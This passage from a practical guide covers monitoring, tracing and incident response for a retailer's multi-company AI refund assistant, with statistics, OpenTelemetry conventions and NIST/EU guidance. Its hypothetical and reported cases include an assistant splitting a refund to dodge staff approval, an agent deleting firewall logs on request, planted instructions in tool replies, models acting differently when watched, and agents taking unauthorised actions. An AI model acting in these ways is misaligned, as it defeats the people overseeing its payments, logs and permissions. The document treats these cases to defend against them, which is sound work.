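Suppose staff check 300 randomly chosen claims and find no wrong refunds. If the true rate of wrong refunds is p, the chance of finding none in 300 independent claims is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.0099. The retailer can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. When a check finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

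For the refund assistant, a 1% error rate would mean 100 wrong refunds a month, five times the retailer's tolerance. At six minutes a claim, the 300 reviews take 30 hours. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.2%, staff would have to review about 1,500 claims and find no errors, which would take 150 hours. Even an assistant with half the permitted error rate would fail this test 78% of the time, because 1,500 claims would usually include at least one error.

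Detecting a change is a different problem. Suppose that in a normal month the assistant completes 90% of claims properly without help from staff, and the retailer wants to notice a fall to 85%. The number of claims it has to judge in each period is approximately:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.90, p₂ is 0.85 and p̄ is their average, 0.875. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% (the significance level) when nothing has changed, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance (the power) of noticing a real fall of this size. The formula gives 686 claims per period, or about 69 hours of review. Weekly comparisons would require this review every week and cover about 30% of all claims.

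The retailer can't detect small changes in rare errors this way. By the same formula, detecting a doubling in wrong refunds from 0.2% to 0.4% would take about 11,700 judged claims in each period, more than the assistant handles in a month. Instead, software can compare every payment with every order to count double refunds exactly, and staff can give extra attention to risky claims, such as those with no recent courier scan.

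These calculations assume the claims are independent. If staff take ten claims from each of 30 days, and a courier's data failure affects every claim on a given day, the 300 reviews provide little more information than 30 would. Finding no errors would then rule out only error rates above 9.5%. Wan and colleagues faced the same problem with tasks that none of their 19 models passed. If the models count as 19 independent attempts, the chance that a model passes such a task could still be as high as 14.6%. If they count as about seven, because many come from the same developers, the limit rises to 34.8%. The retailer should spread its sample across days, couriers and types of claim.

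### Fixed test cases and alert thresholds

Fixed test cases can reveal some changes with far fewer reviews. The retailer could save 300 past claims, with the order records and parcel statuses as they were at the time, and have staff agree on the right decision for each. It would rerun the claims every week and before each change to a prompt or model. Software can compare the refund decisions with the saved answers, so most reruns take almost no staff time.

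Using the same claims each time removes much of the random variation. Suppose that after a prompt change, 18 claims that used to pass now fail and 3 that used to fail now pass, a net fall of five percentage points. If only chance were at work, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur fewer than two times in 1,000. The model's answers vary between runs, so the retailer should repeat the claims that changed before it concludes that the prompt caused the drop.

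Frozen claims leave out the live tracking service and become less typical as customers and couriers change. Staff may also adjust the prompt until the saved claims pass, without improving how it handles other claims. Workshop participants raised this problem with Rao and colleagues as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim at it. The retailer could replace a fifth of the claims each quarter and keep the rest for comparison.

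Live measures need a threshold for action. *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends collecting early production data over a representative period, then using control charts or similar methods to detect departures from that baseline. Suppose the assistant normally passes 6% of its 330 daily claims to staff, or about 20. Chance alone would give that daily count a standard deviation of about 4.3. Control charts commonly set limits three standard deviations from the average, so the retailer would investigate any day with 33 or more such claims.

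The retailer should also investigate a day with fewer than seven, because the check for old parcel statuses may have stopped working. Limits based on a quiet February would set off false alarms every Christmas, so the retailer needs separate limits for busy periods. Some events, such as a double payment, should be investigated even if they happen only once.

### What Anthropic's evaluations missed

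Well-resourced companies also miss faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs that made some Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025:

- Routing: from 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour.
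- Output corruption: from 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- Token selection: a code change in late August exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The system could then drop the likeliest next token.

These faults were in the infrastructure that ran the models, so a test on a healthy server wouldn't have found them. Anthropic admits that its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It had also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. Users' complaints led Anthropic to investigate. It then developed more sensitive evaluations and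 committed to running them continuously on its production systems.

The sampling formula helps explain why the routing bug was hard to detect. Even if the bug had lowered overall success by the full 0.8 points, from 90% to 89.2%, Anthropic would have had to judge about 22,900 answers in each period to have an 80% chance of noticing. The retailer's daily check for silent model updates sends 15 short requests, so it would have had about an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server even once.

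The average also didn't show that some users were affected more than others. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, and their follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server. The retailer should therefore break its results down by courier, day and customer, because a monthly average can look good even when the system fails a few customers every time.

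End-to-end tests can miss faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in spring 2026 to the software around the model, while the API worked normally. One change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasoning behind its actions. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, tests of individual parts and end-to-end tests.

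Another change added an instruction for the model to write shorter answers. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The refund assistant might have a similar fault that appears only when a customer replies two days later, so the fixed claims should include some with long pauses.

### Errors in automated grading

Having another model grade the claims can cut the cost of review, but the grader also makes errors, which matter most when the failures it looks for are rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of wrong refunds and wrongly flags 2% of correct decisions. In a month with 10,000 decisions, including 20 wrong refunds, it flags 18 of the wrong refunds and about 200 correct decisions. If the retailer counted every flag as an error, it would report an error rate of 2.2%, eleven times the true rate of 0.2%.

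The retailer can correct for this if it knows how often the grader errs:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, this gives (0.0218 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.2%. However, the result is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 2.2% and the retailer still used 2%, it would calculate an error rate of about 0.4% and think that wrong refunds had doubled.

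The same grader is much better at choosing claims for people to review. Staff could check all 218 flagged claims in 22 hours and find 18 of the 20 wrong refunds, whereas reviewing all 10,000 claims would take 1,000 hours. They would also have to check some unflagged claims to estimate how many wrong refunds the grader misses. Vaid did this when searching for cheats. A rule-based detector flagged suspicious submissions, and language models read all of those and a random 10% of the others. In the first experiment, only 78% of the flagged submissions were cheats. After Vaid revised the detector, the figure was at least 99.4% in each of the next six experiments.

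Wan and colleagues tested their graders before using them on any model. The graders had to fail a run in which the agent did nothing, pass the reference solution, and fail a solution with corrupted evidence. A reviewer still found six ways to fool the finished grader when trying to do so. The retailer can copy the three tests by giving its grader an empty claim, a claim that staff have decided correctly, and the same claim with the amount changed. None of these tests would reveal that the grader relies on the same outdated parcel statuses as the assistant, so the retailer also needs some claims whose outcome staff have confirmed with the courier.

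### A monthly plan for the refund assistant

The retailer could combine these methods as follows, with the same assumed review times:

| Measure | Claims or parcels a month | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Software matches every refund to an order | 10,000 | Only for mismatches |
| Weekly rerun of the fixed claims | 300 each week | Only for changed results |
| Weekly lookup of 50 known parcels | About 217 | 4 hours |
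| Staff review of claims that the grader flags | About 218 | 22 hours |
| Staff review of randomly chosen claims | 300 | 30 hours |

The plan takes about 56 hours a month, not counting time spent on mismatches and changed results. Random review takes the most time, but it is the only measure here that could reveal a kind of failure nobody had anticipated. At 300 claims a month, the retailer would need more than two months to review the 686 claims required to detect a fall from 90% to 85%. By then the fall would have affected more than 1,000 extra claims, unless the fixed set of claims or an alert had revealed it first.

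## Logging and tracing across components

When staff find a wrong refund among the month's 300 random claims, the retailer has to work out which component caused it. The evidence is in logs at four companies, which use different formats and clocks. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logs among the problems that practitioners report. A trace links the records of every step taken for one request, across all components.

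### How a trace works

When a claim arrives, the retailer's orchestration code creates a random identifier, the trace ID, and attaches it to everything the assistant does for that claim. Each model call, tool call or hand-off to another agent produces a span, which is a record of that operation with its name, start and end times, result and any details the developer chose to include. Each span also has its own ID and the ID of its parent, the span that started it. For example, when the email writer calls the model, the parent of that call's span is the email writer's span, whose parent is the main assistant's span. Software can use these IDs to arrange all the spans for a claim in a tree.

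Programs also have to pass the IDs to each other. Under a web standard called Trace Context, the calling program includes in its request a short line of text with the trace ID and the ID of the current span. The receiving program starts a new span with the same trace ID and records the caller's span as the parent. If the receiving program ignores the line, that branch of the tree ends at the call.

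Parent links also help when clocks are wrong. If the order-search server's clock is two seconds behind, its span will seem to start before the search was requested, but the link still shows which request caused it.

A trace usually covers one request, so a customer who replies two days later starts a new trace. A conversation ID links the two traces. The monitoring company Honeycomb requires this ID on every span in an agent conversation.

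A trace contains only the steps that someone programmed the system to record. If the retailer's code does not record its check on the age of a parcel status, the trace looks the same whether or not the check ran.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data. Its semantic conventions set standard names for operations and their details, so one tool can read spans from many programs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool.

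OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming a model call's span after the operation and the requested model, as in "chat lab-model-4". The span's kind should normally be "client", but may be "internal" if the model runs in the same process as the calling program. The hosted model's spans would therefore be "client" spans, which makes it easy to list the places where a claim leaves the retailer's own software.

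The monitoring vendor OpenObserve explains that two of the standard details are the model the caller requested and the model that answered. Comparing them on every call takes almost no work, but it would reveal a model change only if the lab declares it in its replies, so the retailer still needs its daily test for undeclared changes.

The conventions have grown quickly. Greptime (2026), a database company, traces the changes through five releases. Version 1.38 added an event for evaluations, which could hold a grader's verdict on a refund. Version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and version 1.40 added a span for retrieval, such as the order search. Version 1.41 split the span for invoking an agent into client and internal forms.

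The agent conventions still have the status "Development", and OpenObserve warns that they change more often than those for simple chat calls. Version 1.37, for example, replaced the label "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says existing software should keep its older labels until someone opts in to the new ones. Two components of one assistant can therefore label the same fact differently, and a search for one label will miss records that use the other. The retailer should record which version of the conventions each component uses and translate the labels when it stores the spans.

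### A refund trace that breaks off

Suppose a customer claims on Tuesday afternoon that a £40 kettle never arrived. The assistant pays, and a reviewer later learns that the courier delivered the kettle on Monday at 11:15. This is the trace as far as the payment, with times in seconds:

| Span | Parent | Start | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invoke agent: refund assistant | None | 0.00 | 9.60 | Refund paid |
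| 2. Safety filter | 1 | 0.00 | 0.05 | Message passed |
| 3. Chat: hosted model | 1 | 0.05 | 1.60 | Requests the order |
| 4. Execute tool: order search | 1 | 1.65 | 0.10 | Kettle, £40, parcel number |
| 5. Chat: hosted model | 1 | 1.75 | 1.50 | Requests the parcel's status |
| 6. Execute tool: parcel tracking | 1 | 3.25 | 0.80 | "Lost in transit", updated Tuesday 09:40 |
| **No record of the tracking company's work** | 6 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
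| 7. Chat: hosted model | 1 | 4.05 | 1.70 | Requests a £40 refund |
| 8. Execute tool: payments API | 1 | 5.75 | 0.60 | Refund confirmed |

The trace rules out a fault in most of the retailer's own parts. The order search found the right order, the assistant asked about the right parcel, the status was less than 24 hours old by its own time stamp, and the model made a reasonable decision from it. The fault lies beyond span 6, but the trace can't show where. The driver may have forgotten to scan the parcel, or the tracking company may have put a new time on an old record. The 0.80 seconds cover the whole time between the request and the reply, so they don't help locate the fault.

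ASD's ACSC and its partners warn about the "monitoring boundary", the limit of what an organisation can observe. The missing record lies outside this boundary, which can differ from the system boundary. For example, the hosted model's version and settings are inside the retailer's system, but the model's internal operation is outside the monitoring boundary. The agencies also point out that a malicious agent could use a tool to take data out unnoticed, and that a faulty tool could leak data by accident. A trace of the retailer's own steps would show only that a request went out.

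A Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal offers a partial remedy by specifying how to send the trace ID and parent ID with a tool call, in a field called "_meta". The documentation for Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, describes adding these IDs to outgoing calls. According to the documentation, version 2 of the official MCP package for Python passes them on without extra code.

The tracking company's server can then record its own spans under the retailer's trace ID. Those spans go to the tracking company's log store, and the retailer can't see them unless the company shares them. So OpenObserve's comment that developers can usually see only the client side of an MCP connection still applies when another company runs the tool. The shared ID is useful anyway, because the retailer can quote it in a complaint and the tracking company can use it to find the exact request.

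### Records at the connection

The retailer owns its end of the connection, and can record a good deal there without the supplier's help:

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Parcel number sent, with the time | Whether the assistant asked about the right parcel |
| Full reply, with the time it arrived | What the tracking company reported |
| Time of the courier's last scan, if supplied | How old the status was |
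| Server address and tool description | Whether the assistant used the approved tool |
| Errors and repeated requests | Whether the reply came after a failure |
| What the retailer's code did with the reply | Whether it accepted the status or passed the case to staff |

These records show what the tracking company reported, but not whether it was true. The retailer can learn more by looking up the same parcel again a few days later and storing both answers. If the second lookup returns "delivered Monday 11:15", the first status was wrong when the assistant used it. Repeating every lookup would add at most about 10,000 calls a month, and comparing the pairs would show which couriers' data tend to arrive late.

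The six agencies recommend logging an agent's tool use and the results in human-readable form. They also want a single audit log for all messages between agents, and records of every change to an identity or privilege. For the refund assistant, a privilege entry would show who raised the refund limit from £100 to £250, when, and who approved it. Without that entry, a £180 refund looks like a model fault, even though it happened because a manager raised the limit.

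The internal processes that operators are advised to monitor include the agent's reasoning and its use of memory. Models may behave differently when they detect that someone is watching or testing them, so their written reasoning is incomplete evidence of why they acted. The retailer should give more weight to the tool calls, which its own code recorded.

An agent must also not be able to edit the logs. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has broad write access and does both. The agencies recommend keeping agents away from log storage and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

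A supplier might still suspect that the retailer had altered its own log. In a draft concept paper from NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can log actions in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and leave the question open for comment.

One established but partial safeguard is to include in each log entry a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. If the retailer sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party every night, it can't rewrite the whole chain without detection either. The technique can reveal changes made after the code writes an entry, but not whether the entry was false when written.

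### Agent identity

A trace is of little use for accountability if the retailer can't tell which person or program made each call. Companies often give software a service account, which is a login for a program instead of a person. Suppose the refund assistant, the staff refund screen and an overnight accounting program all use one service account at the payments company, and a customer receives a £40 refund twice. The payments company's log correctly shows two refunds from the same account, but the retailer can't tell from it whether the assistant retried a lost request, an employee also paid the claim, or a thief used a stolen key.

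The old practice of using service accounts is riskier with agents. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* explains that a service account is designed for one program connecting to one system under fixed terms, whereas an agent chooses its own actions and tools while it runs.

NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* argues that gaps in accountability arise when people or agents share credentials. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. A fixed API key can't establish which agent is acting, because anyone who obtains the key can use it. NIST adds that such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and even in logs. The retailer should therefore keep the credentials used in its tool calls out of its traces.

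Letting an agent use a person's login causes the same trouble. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for digital identity, told NIST that the agent's actions then become indistinguishable from the person's in every audit log. Its members report that private equity firms have deployed AI assistants this way, with access to email and shared documents. If a refund assistant worked under an employee's login, the employee could be blamed for the assistant's mistakes, or could issue a fraudulent refund and blame the assistant.

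A compromised agent can also leave a log that looks normal. The six agencies describe a purchasing agent with broad access to finance and contract systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Every log entry carries the trusted agent's name, which delays detection. Narrow permissions would limit this attack. Giving each agent a separate identity wouldn't prevent it, but the retailer could then revoke one agent's access without stopping the others.

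The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity bound to facts such as a signature of its current code and model. The system would check these facts at every critical operation. The refund log would then record which version of the assistant paid a claim. A model behind another company's API is harder to include because the retailer can't sign weights it can't access.

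The retailer should also record who authorised an agent's actions. Booth and colleagues want to tie those actions back to the person who authorised them. This property is called non-repudiation because the person can't credibly deny the authorisation later. For a refund on a £600 television, the payment record would name the refund assistant and the employee who approved the refund.

That approval may not show that the employee read the case, however. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" by reflex. The retailer could record how long each case was open before the employee approved it, since a run of two-second approvals suggests that nobody was reading the cases.

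NIST plans a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. Booth and colleagues limit the first stage of the project to agents inside an enterprise and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. The retailer will therefore need other guidance on a courier's claims agent.

### Finding the component at fault

Even a complete trace takes time to read, and researchers have tested whether software can find the fault in it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure from a close study of 150 traces, in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. For example, an agent may withhold information from another, ignore what another told it, or stop too early. Human annotators applied the categories consistently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement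 and 0 is no better than chance. The researchers then used a language model to label more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks.

The retailer can use a category to decide what kind of mistake to look for, but not to find where it happened. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. The researchers then had language models look for the error by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half they judged to contain it.

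The best method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for identifying the step where the error occurred was right only 14.2% of the time. Reading the whole log worked better for identifying the agent, and reading one step at a time worked better for identifying the step. A reviewer using the software to investigate seven wrong refunds would start at the right step in about one of them.

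*Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) later improved on this by having the model suggest a hidden cause, propose a small correction and predict whether the run would then have succeeded. This raised step accuracy on the same data from 16.7% to 47.5% for automatically built systems and from 12.1% to 29.3% for hand-built ones. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) set models the harder task of finding and classifying 841 errors in 148 structured traces, and the best model scored 11%.

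All of these results come from 2025 models, and current ones probably do better. The retailer can test the software on its own assistant by planting known faults in fifty saved claims, such as a wrong amount in the note to the email writer, and counting how often the software identifies the right span.

No such method can find what the trace omits. In the kettle claim, every recorded step looks correct, so software that must choose a culprit may well blame the model for trusting the status. The retailer can test that directly by applying Zhang's definition of a decisive step:

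1. Load the saved inputs for the claim, with a dummy payments tool so that no money moves.
2. Run the claim ten times with the status the assistant received.
3. Run it ten more times with the correct status, "delivered Monday 11:15".
4. Compare the decisions.

If the assistant pays all ten times in the first set and never in the second, the wrong status was decisive. If it still pays four times out of ten when the status is correct, the model or prompt also needs attention. The test is possible only if the log includes the full text of the inputs, which is the part people object to most.

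### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as the hiring tool in Dublin. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it. The article sets detailed minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result.

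Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for some systems. If the Dublin branch rejects an applicant in March and the applicant complains in October, logs kept for only six months will already be gone.

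Each company's duty covers only the logs under its control. The software vendor and the retailer could both comply while the video-scoring company, which is neither provider nor deployer of the hiring tool, keeps no logs. Article 12 doesn't require a common trace ID either. The vendor would have to use its written agreement under Article 25(4) to get the history of the scores and a way to match it to each applicant. Articles 12 and 19 start to apply to hiring tools on the same day as Article 26.

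Under one control in ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation decides at which stages of an AI system's life to keep event logs, which must cover at least the period when the system is in use. The control doesn't specify what each entry contains or how long the organisation keeps it. An auditor could therefore accept a log that shows only that the assistant handled 10,000 claims, provided the retailer had a reasoned policy.

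### Privacy, storage and confidentiality

The prompts and replies in a trace often contain personal data. According to OpenObserve, this is why the OpenTelemetry conventions don't record them by default. A customer explaining a late parcel might mention an illness or a divorce, and data protection law in the UK and the EU also limits how long a company may keep such details. Without the prompts and replies, though, the trace shows that the model ran for 1.70 seconds but not what input it received, which makes the replay test impossible.

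Storage is a smaller problem for refunds than the six agencies' warnings about log size might suggest. Each model call receives all the earlier text again, so a log of full inputs repeats itself. If the first input is p kilobytes and each step adds d, then n calls take up:

total = np + dn(n − 1) ÷ 2

If the first input is 20 kilobytes and each step adds 2, logging the assistant's four main calls takes 92 kilobytes per claim, or under 1 gigabyte a month for 10,000 claims. An agent that makes 200 calls per task would need about 44 megabytes per task, or about 440 gigabytes for 10,000 tasks. Storing only the new text at each step would reduce the 44 megabytes to about 0.4 without losing information. Reading this much material is harder than storing it, and the agencies note that repetitive, loosely structured logs hide useful signals.

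The retailer could keep the full text for 90 days and a shorter record of each trace for a year, with the span names, times, versions, amounts and decisions, and a random code in place of the customer's name. The retailer would also need a way to suspend deletion after an incident. Its traces take up less than a gigabyte a month, so it doesn't need to save space by keeping only a sample, as many companies do. A wrong refund may be discovered weeks later, and a sample would probably not include its trace.

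Suppliers have reason to withhold logs, because opening them to one customer would expose other customers' data. The tracking company's records cover many retailers' parcels, and the AI lab's servers handle prompts from competing firms. An extract limited to one trace ID avoids most of this exposure, and suppliers are more likely to agree to that in a retailer's contract than to general access.

If the retailer stores complete traces in another company's hosted monitoring product, that product receives the names, addresses and complaints of every customer who asks for a refund. The product then meets the data-flow test for the system boundary, so the retailer should add it to the scope statement even though it plays no part in refund decisions.

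## Incidents that cross company lines

If the traces show that thirty wrong refunds in one week relied on the same courier's data, the retailer has to stop the assistant from paying more of these claims, decide which suppliers to call and find out whether any law requires a report. Much of this depends on the kind of incident.

For the retailer's own purposes, an incident is an event that caused harm or broke a control, and a near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have done so. Official definitions are narrower, and an event may meet one but not another.

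### Official definitions

- Cybersecurity incident: under the US statutory definition that NIST uses, an event that jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or is about to. Breaking a law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy also counts, as does an imminent threat of doing so.
- Serious incident: under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms. These are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.
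- SI control incident: an event in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set on its task, or the measures that keep it under human oversight.

The last definition comes from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

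In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. The EU defines an incident by the harm it causes. One event can meet several definitions, such as when an agent breaks into another company's server without anyone telling it to.

| Case | Cybersecurity incident | EU serious incident | SI control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
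| The tracking tool returns a false status by mistake | Normally no | Only if one of the four harms follows | No |
| An attacker plants instructions in the tool's reply | Yes | Only if one of the four harms follows | No, because the attacker directed the action |
| The assistant splits a £180 refund into two payments of £90 to avoid staff approval | Possibly, if it broke a security or acceptable-use policy | Only if one of the four harms follows | Yes, if the breach is significant |

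In the first case, the assistant stays within its limits and nobody attacks anything. Wrongly refunding a £40 kettle isn't serious harm to property either. The same kind of fault could be a serious incident in the Dublin hiring tool if the video-scoring service gave lower scores to applicants with a particular accent and the rejections broke EU equality law.

For the second case, the three US agencies specify that actions resulting from planted instructions count as instructed. The NSA (2026) press release more loosely describes control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". That would include a refund requested by an attacker, but the definition in the guidance is the better one to use.

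The third case resembles one of the agencies' examples, unauthorised financial transactions. If the retailer's code had detected the split and blocked both payments, the event would have been a near-miss.

The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) reports that India's cybersecurity agency found agents accessing confidential data during tests, and separately found criminals abusing agentic tools. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, agents using models from OpenAI and Anthropic also took unauthorised actions online during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute.

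In the first hour, the retailer may be unable to tell whether an attack caused the two £90 payments or the agent made them unprompted. The payments look the same in the payments company's log either way, and only a trace with the full tool replies would reveal planted text. The retailer should therefore stop the payments before it classifies the incident.

It also needs its own threshold for declaring an incident, because its most likely serious failure is probably a supplier unknowingly sending false data, which normally falls outside all three definitions. For example, it might declare an incident whenever five wrong refunds in a day share a cause.

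### The ten practices

The agencies' guidance sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place; 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected behaviour; 4. Test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence; 6. Limit the damage and stop the agent's unwanted actions |
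| Recover | 7. Check that containment works, and tighten it, before restarting the agent |
| Report | 8. Work with those affected; 9. Tell the government; 10. Inform the public |

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but they add that the practices "may also apply" to deployers of such agents. NSA urges every organisation that uses SI to adopt them. The refund assistant takes ten short steps, so it is very different from the agents the guidance mainly covers, but most of the practices suit it with some adjustment.

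Under the first practice, an organisation gives an agent only the access its task requires, limits communication between agents and routes network traffic through a monitored gateway. It also writes a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and software enforces the policy automatically. The agencies advise organisations to design security on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses. This is a stronger assumption than a retailer would usually make about a refund program, but it is sensible when the program has permission to make payments.

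The second practice includes scoring the severity of incidents and near-misses, running drills, and giving outsiders a way to report problems. Another customer of the tracking company, for example, might notice the false statuses before the retailer does and alert it.

Preparation takes longer for a system with several suppliers. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at AWS, advised a NIST workshop in May to catalogue every credential assigned to software, map the data flows and document how the system fails. Saul also recommends a decision tree that shows what an organisation can isolate without breaking production, and the consequences of doing nothing. For this, the retailer can build on its scope statement by adding an emergency contact for each supplier and a way to disconnect that supplier.

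Suppliers also have to agree in advance to report problems. NAESB's *CISA Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPG) 2.0 Excerpts* recommends that contracts require suppliers to notify customers of security incidents and vulnerabilities within a time the customer sets. A retailer that copied this wording wouldn't hear about false parcel statuses, because they aren't security incidents. Its contract should cover data faults as well.

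Detection is similarly weak when the monitor and the assistant rely on the same supplier's data. The retailer could test its monitors by feeding twenty false statuses to a test copy of the assistant and seeing which alarms go off. It should also run this test on a Sunday, when there may be nobody in the office to respond to an alarm and stop payments.

### Criticism on behalf of affected third parties

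An agent can harm an organisation that never chose to use it. *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site* (Jones, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister rebuked OpenAI for its slow response after one of its agents targeted a government website.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the new guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, which helps organisations prepare for, detect and respond to threats in cloud environments (CPO Magazine, *Ariel Parnes*). Victims of rogue agents are potential Mitiga customers, so Parnes has a commercial interest in the argument.

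The criticism is partly right. The guidance calls for a channel to receive third parties' reports and makes coordination with them the eighth practice, but it leaves both measures to the organisation that runs the agent. If that organisation is slow to answer, as the Australian government found, the victim has to rely on its own plan.

Such a plan could draw on a self-check from the security training organisation SANS, which covers whether an organisation would know whom to call, what to request and what it owes its own customers if a supplier's internal test breached its systems. The retailer could record these three things for each supplier in its scope statement.

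At the May workshop, Nelson (2026) explained in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that NIST's existing response guide is for cybersecurity incidents, in which an AI system may be the victim or the target. NIST lists updating that guide and clarifying how developers, deployers and users share responsibility among its future work. Until then, the retailer has to agree with its suppliers on who does what.

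### Shutting down a system with several owners

NIST's risk framework has a matching requirement, Manage 2.4, that an organisation have mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. For the refund assistant, superseding could mean that staff take over the decisions, disengaging could mean that the assistant loses access to payments but still answers questions, and deactivating could mean that it stops altogether. The retailer should name an employee on every shift who can order any of these without asking a manager.

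To disengage the assistant, the retailer has to revoke credentials at more than one company. A key for the payments API stays valid until it expires or the payments company cancels it, so deleting it from the retailer's server doesn't stop a thief who has a copy. The retailer also has keys at the AI lab, the tracking company and perhaps a hosted monitoring product. It should usually have the payments key canceled first, because that stops further payments. But if the staff refund screen uses the same key, the people who are supposed to take over can't issue refunds either.

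Closing an account may delete the session records that show who used it, so the retailer should export them first if it can do so in minutes. When money is leaving quickly, it should cancel the key first, even if that deletes some records.

Stopping the main agent may leave other work running. The email writer could still have a note to promise £40, and the code that retries failed payments could have requests queued. The retailer's code should block all tool calls, then stop the main agent and every sub-agent on its list, then empty the queues. Otherwise, customers may receive emails about payments that will never arrive.

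Some actions can't be undone once they reach another company's system:

| Action | Can the retailer reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Refund to a card | Only while it is pending, and only if the payments company allows it |
| Email promising a refund | No, but it can send a correction |
| Compensation claim filed with a courier | Yes, if the courier accepts a withdrawal |
| Note in the assistant's memory | Yes, but staff must also recheck decisions that used it |
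| Customer's address sent to another company | No, it can only ask for deletion |

Software can automate part of the response. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects an agent's incident, contains it, restores a safe state and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. The paper evaluates the system on coding agents, computer-use agents and agents that control a physical or simulated body, with results judged by hand. It reports robust results for coding agents, but marks remediation as not applicable where an incident was irreversible. For refunds, a short delay before payment may therefore be more useful than a sophisticated recovery program. If the retailer held each refund for two hours, it could cancel any refund issued in the previous two hours without anyone's help.

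A supplier may also fail or refuse service during an incident. SANS asks whether an organisation could switch to capacity it controls if its model provider refused to process its material. The retailer could keep a second model ready, but switching models would make the assistant a different system from the one the retailer tested, so it should run the fixed refund cases on the second model each month. Having staff handle the claims is safer but costly. At six minutes each, the usual 330 claims a day would take 33 hours, or the full working day of about five people.

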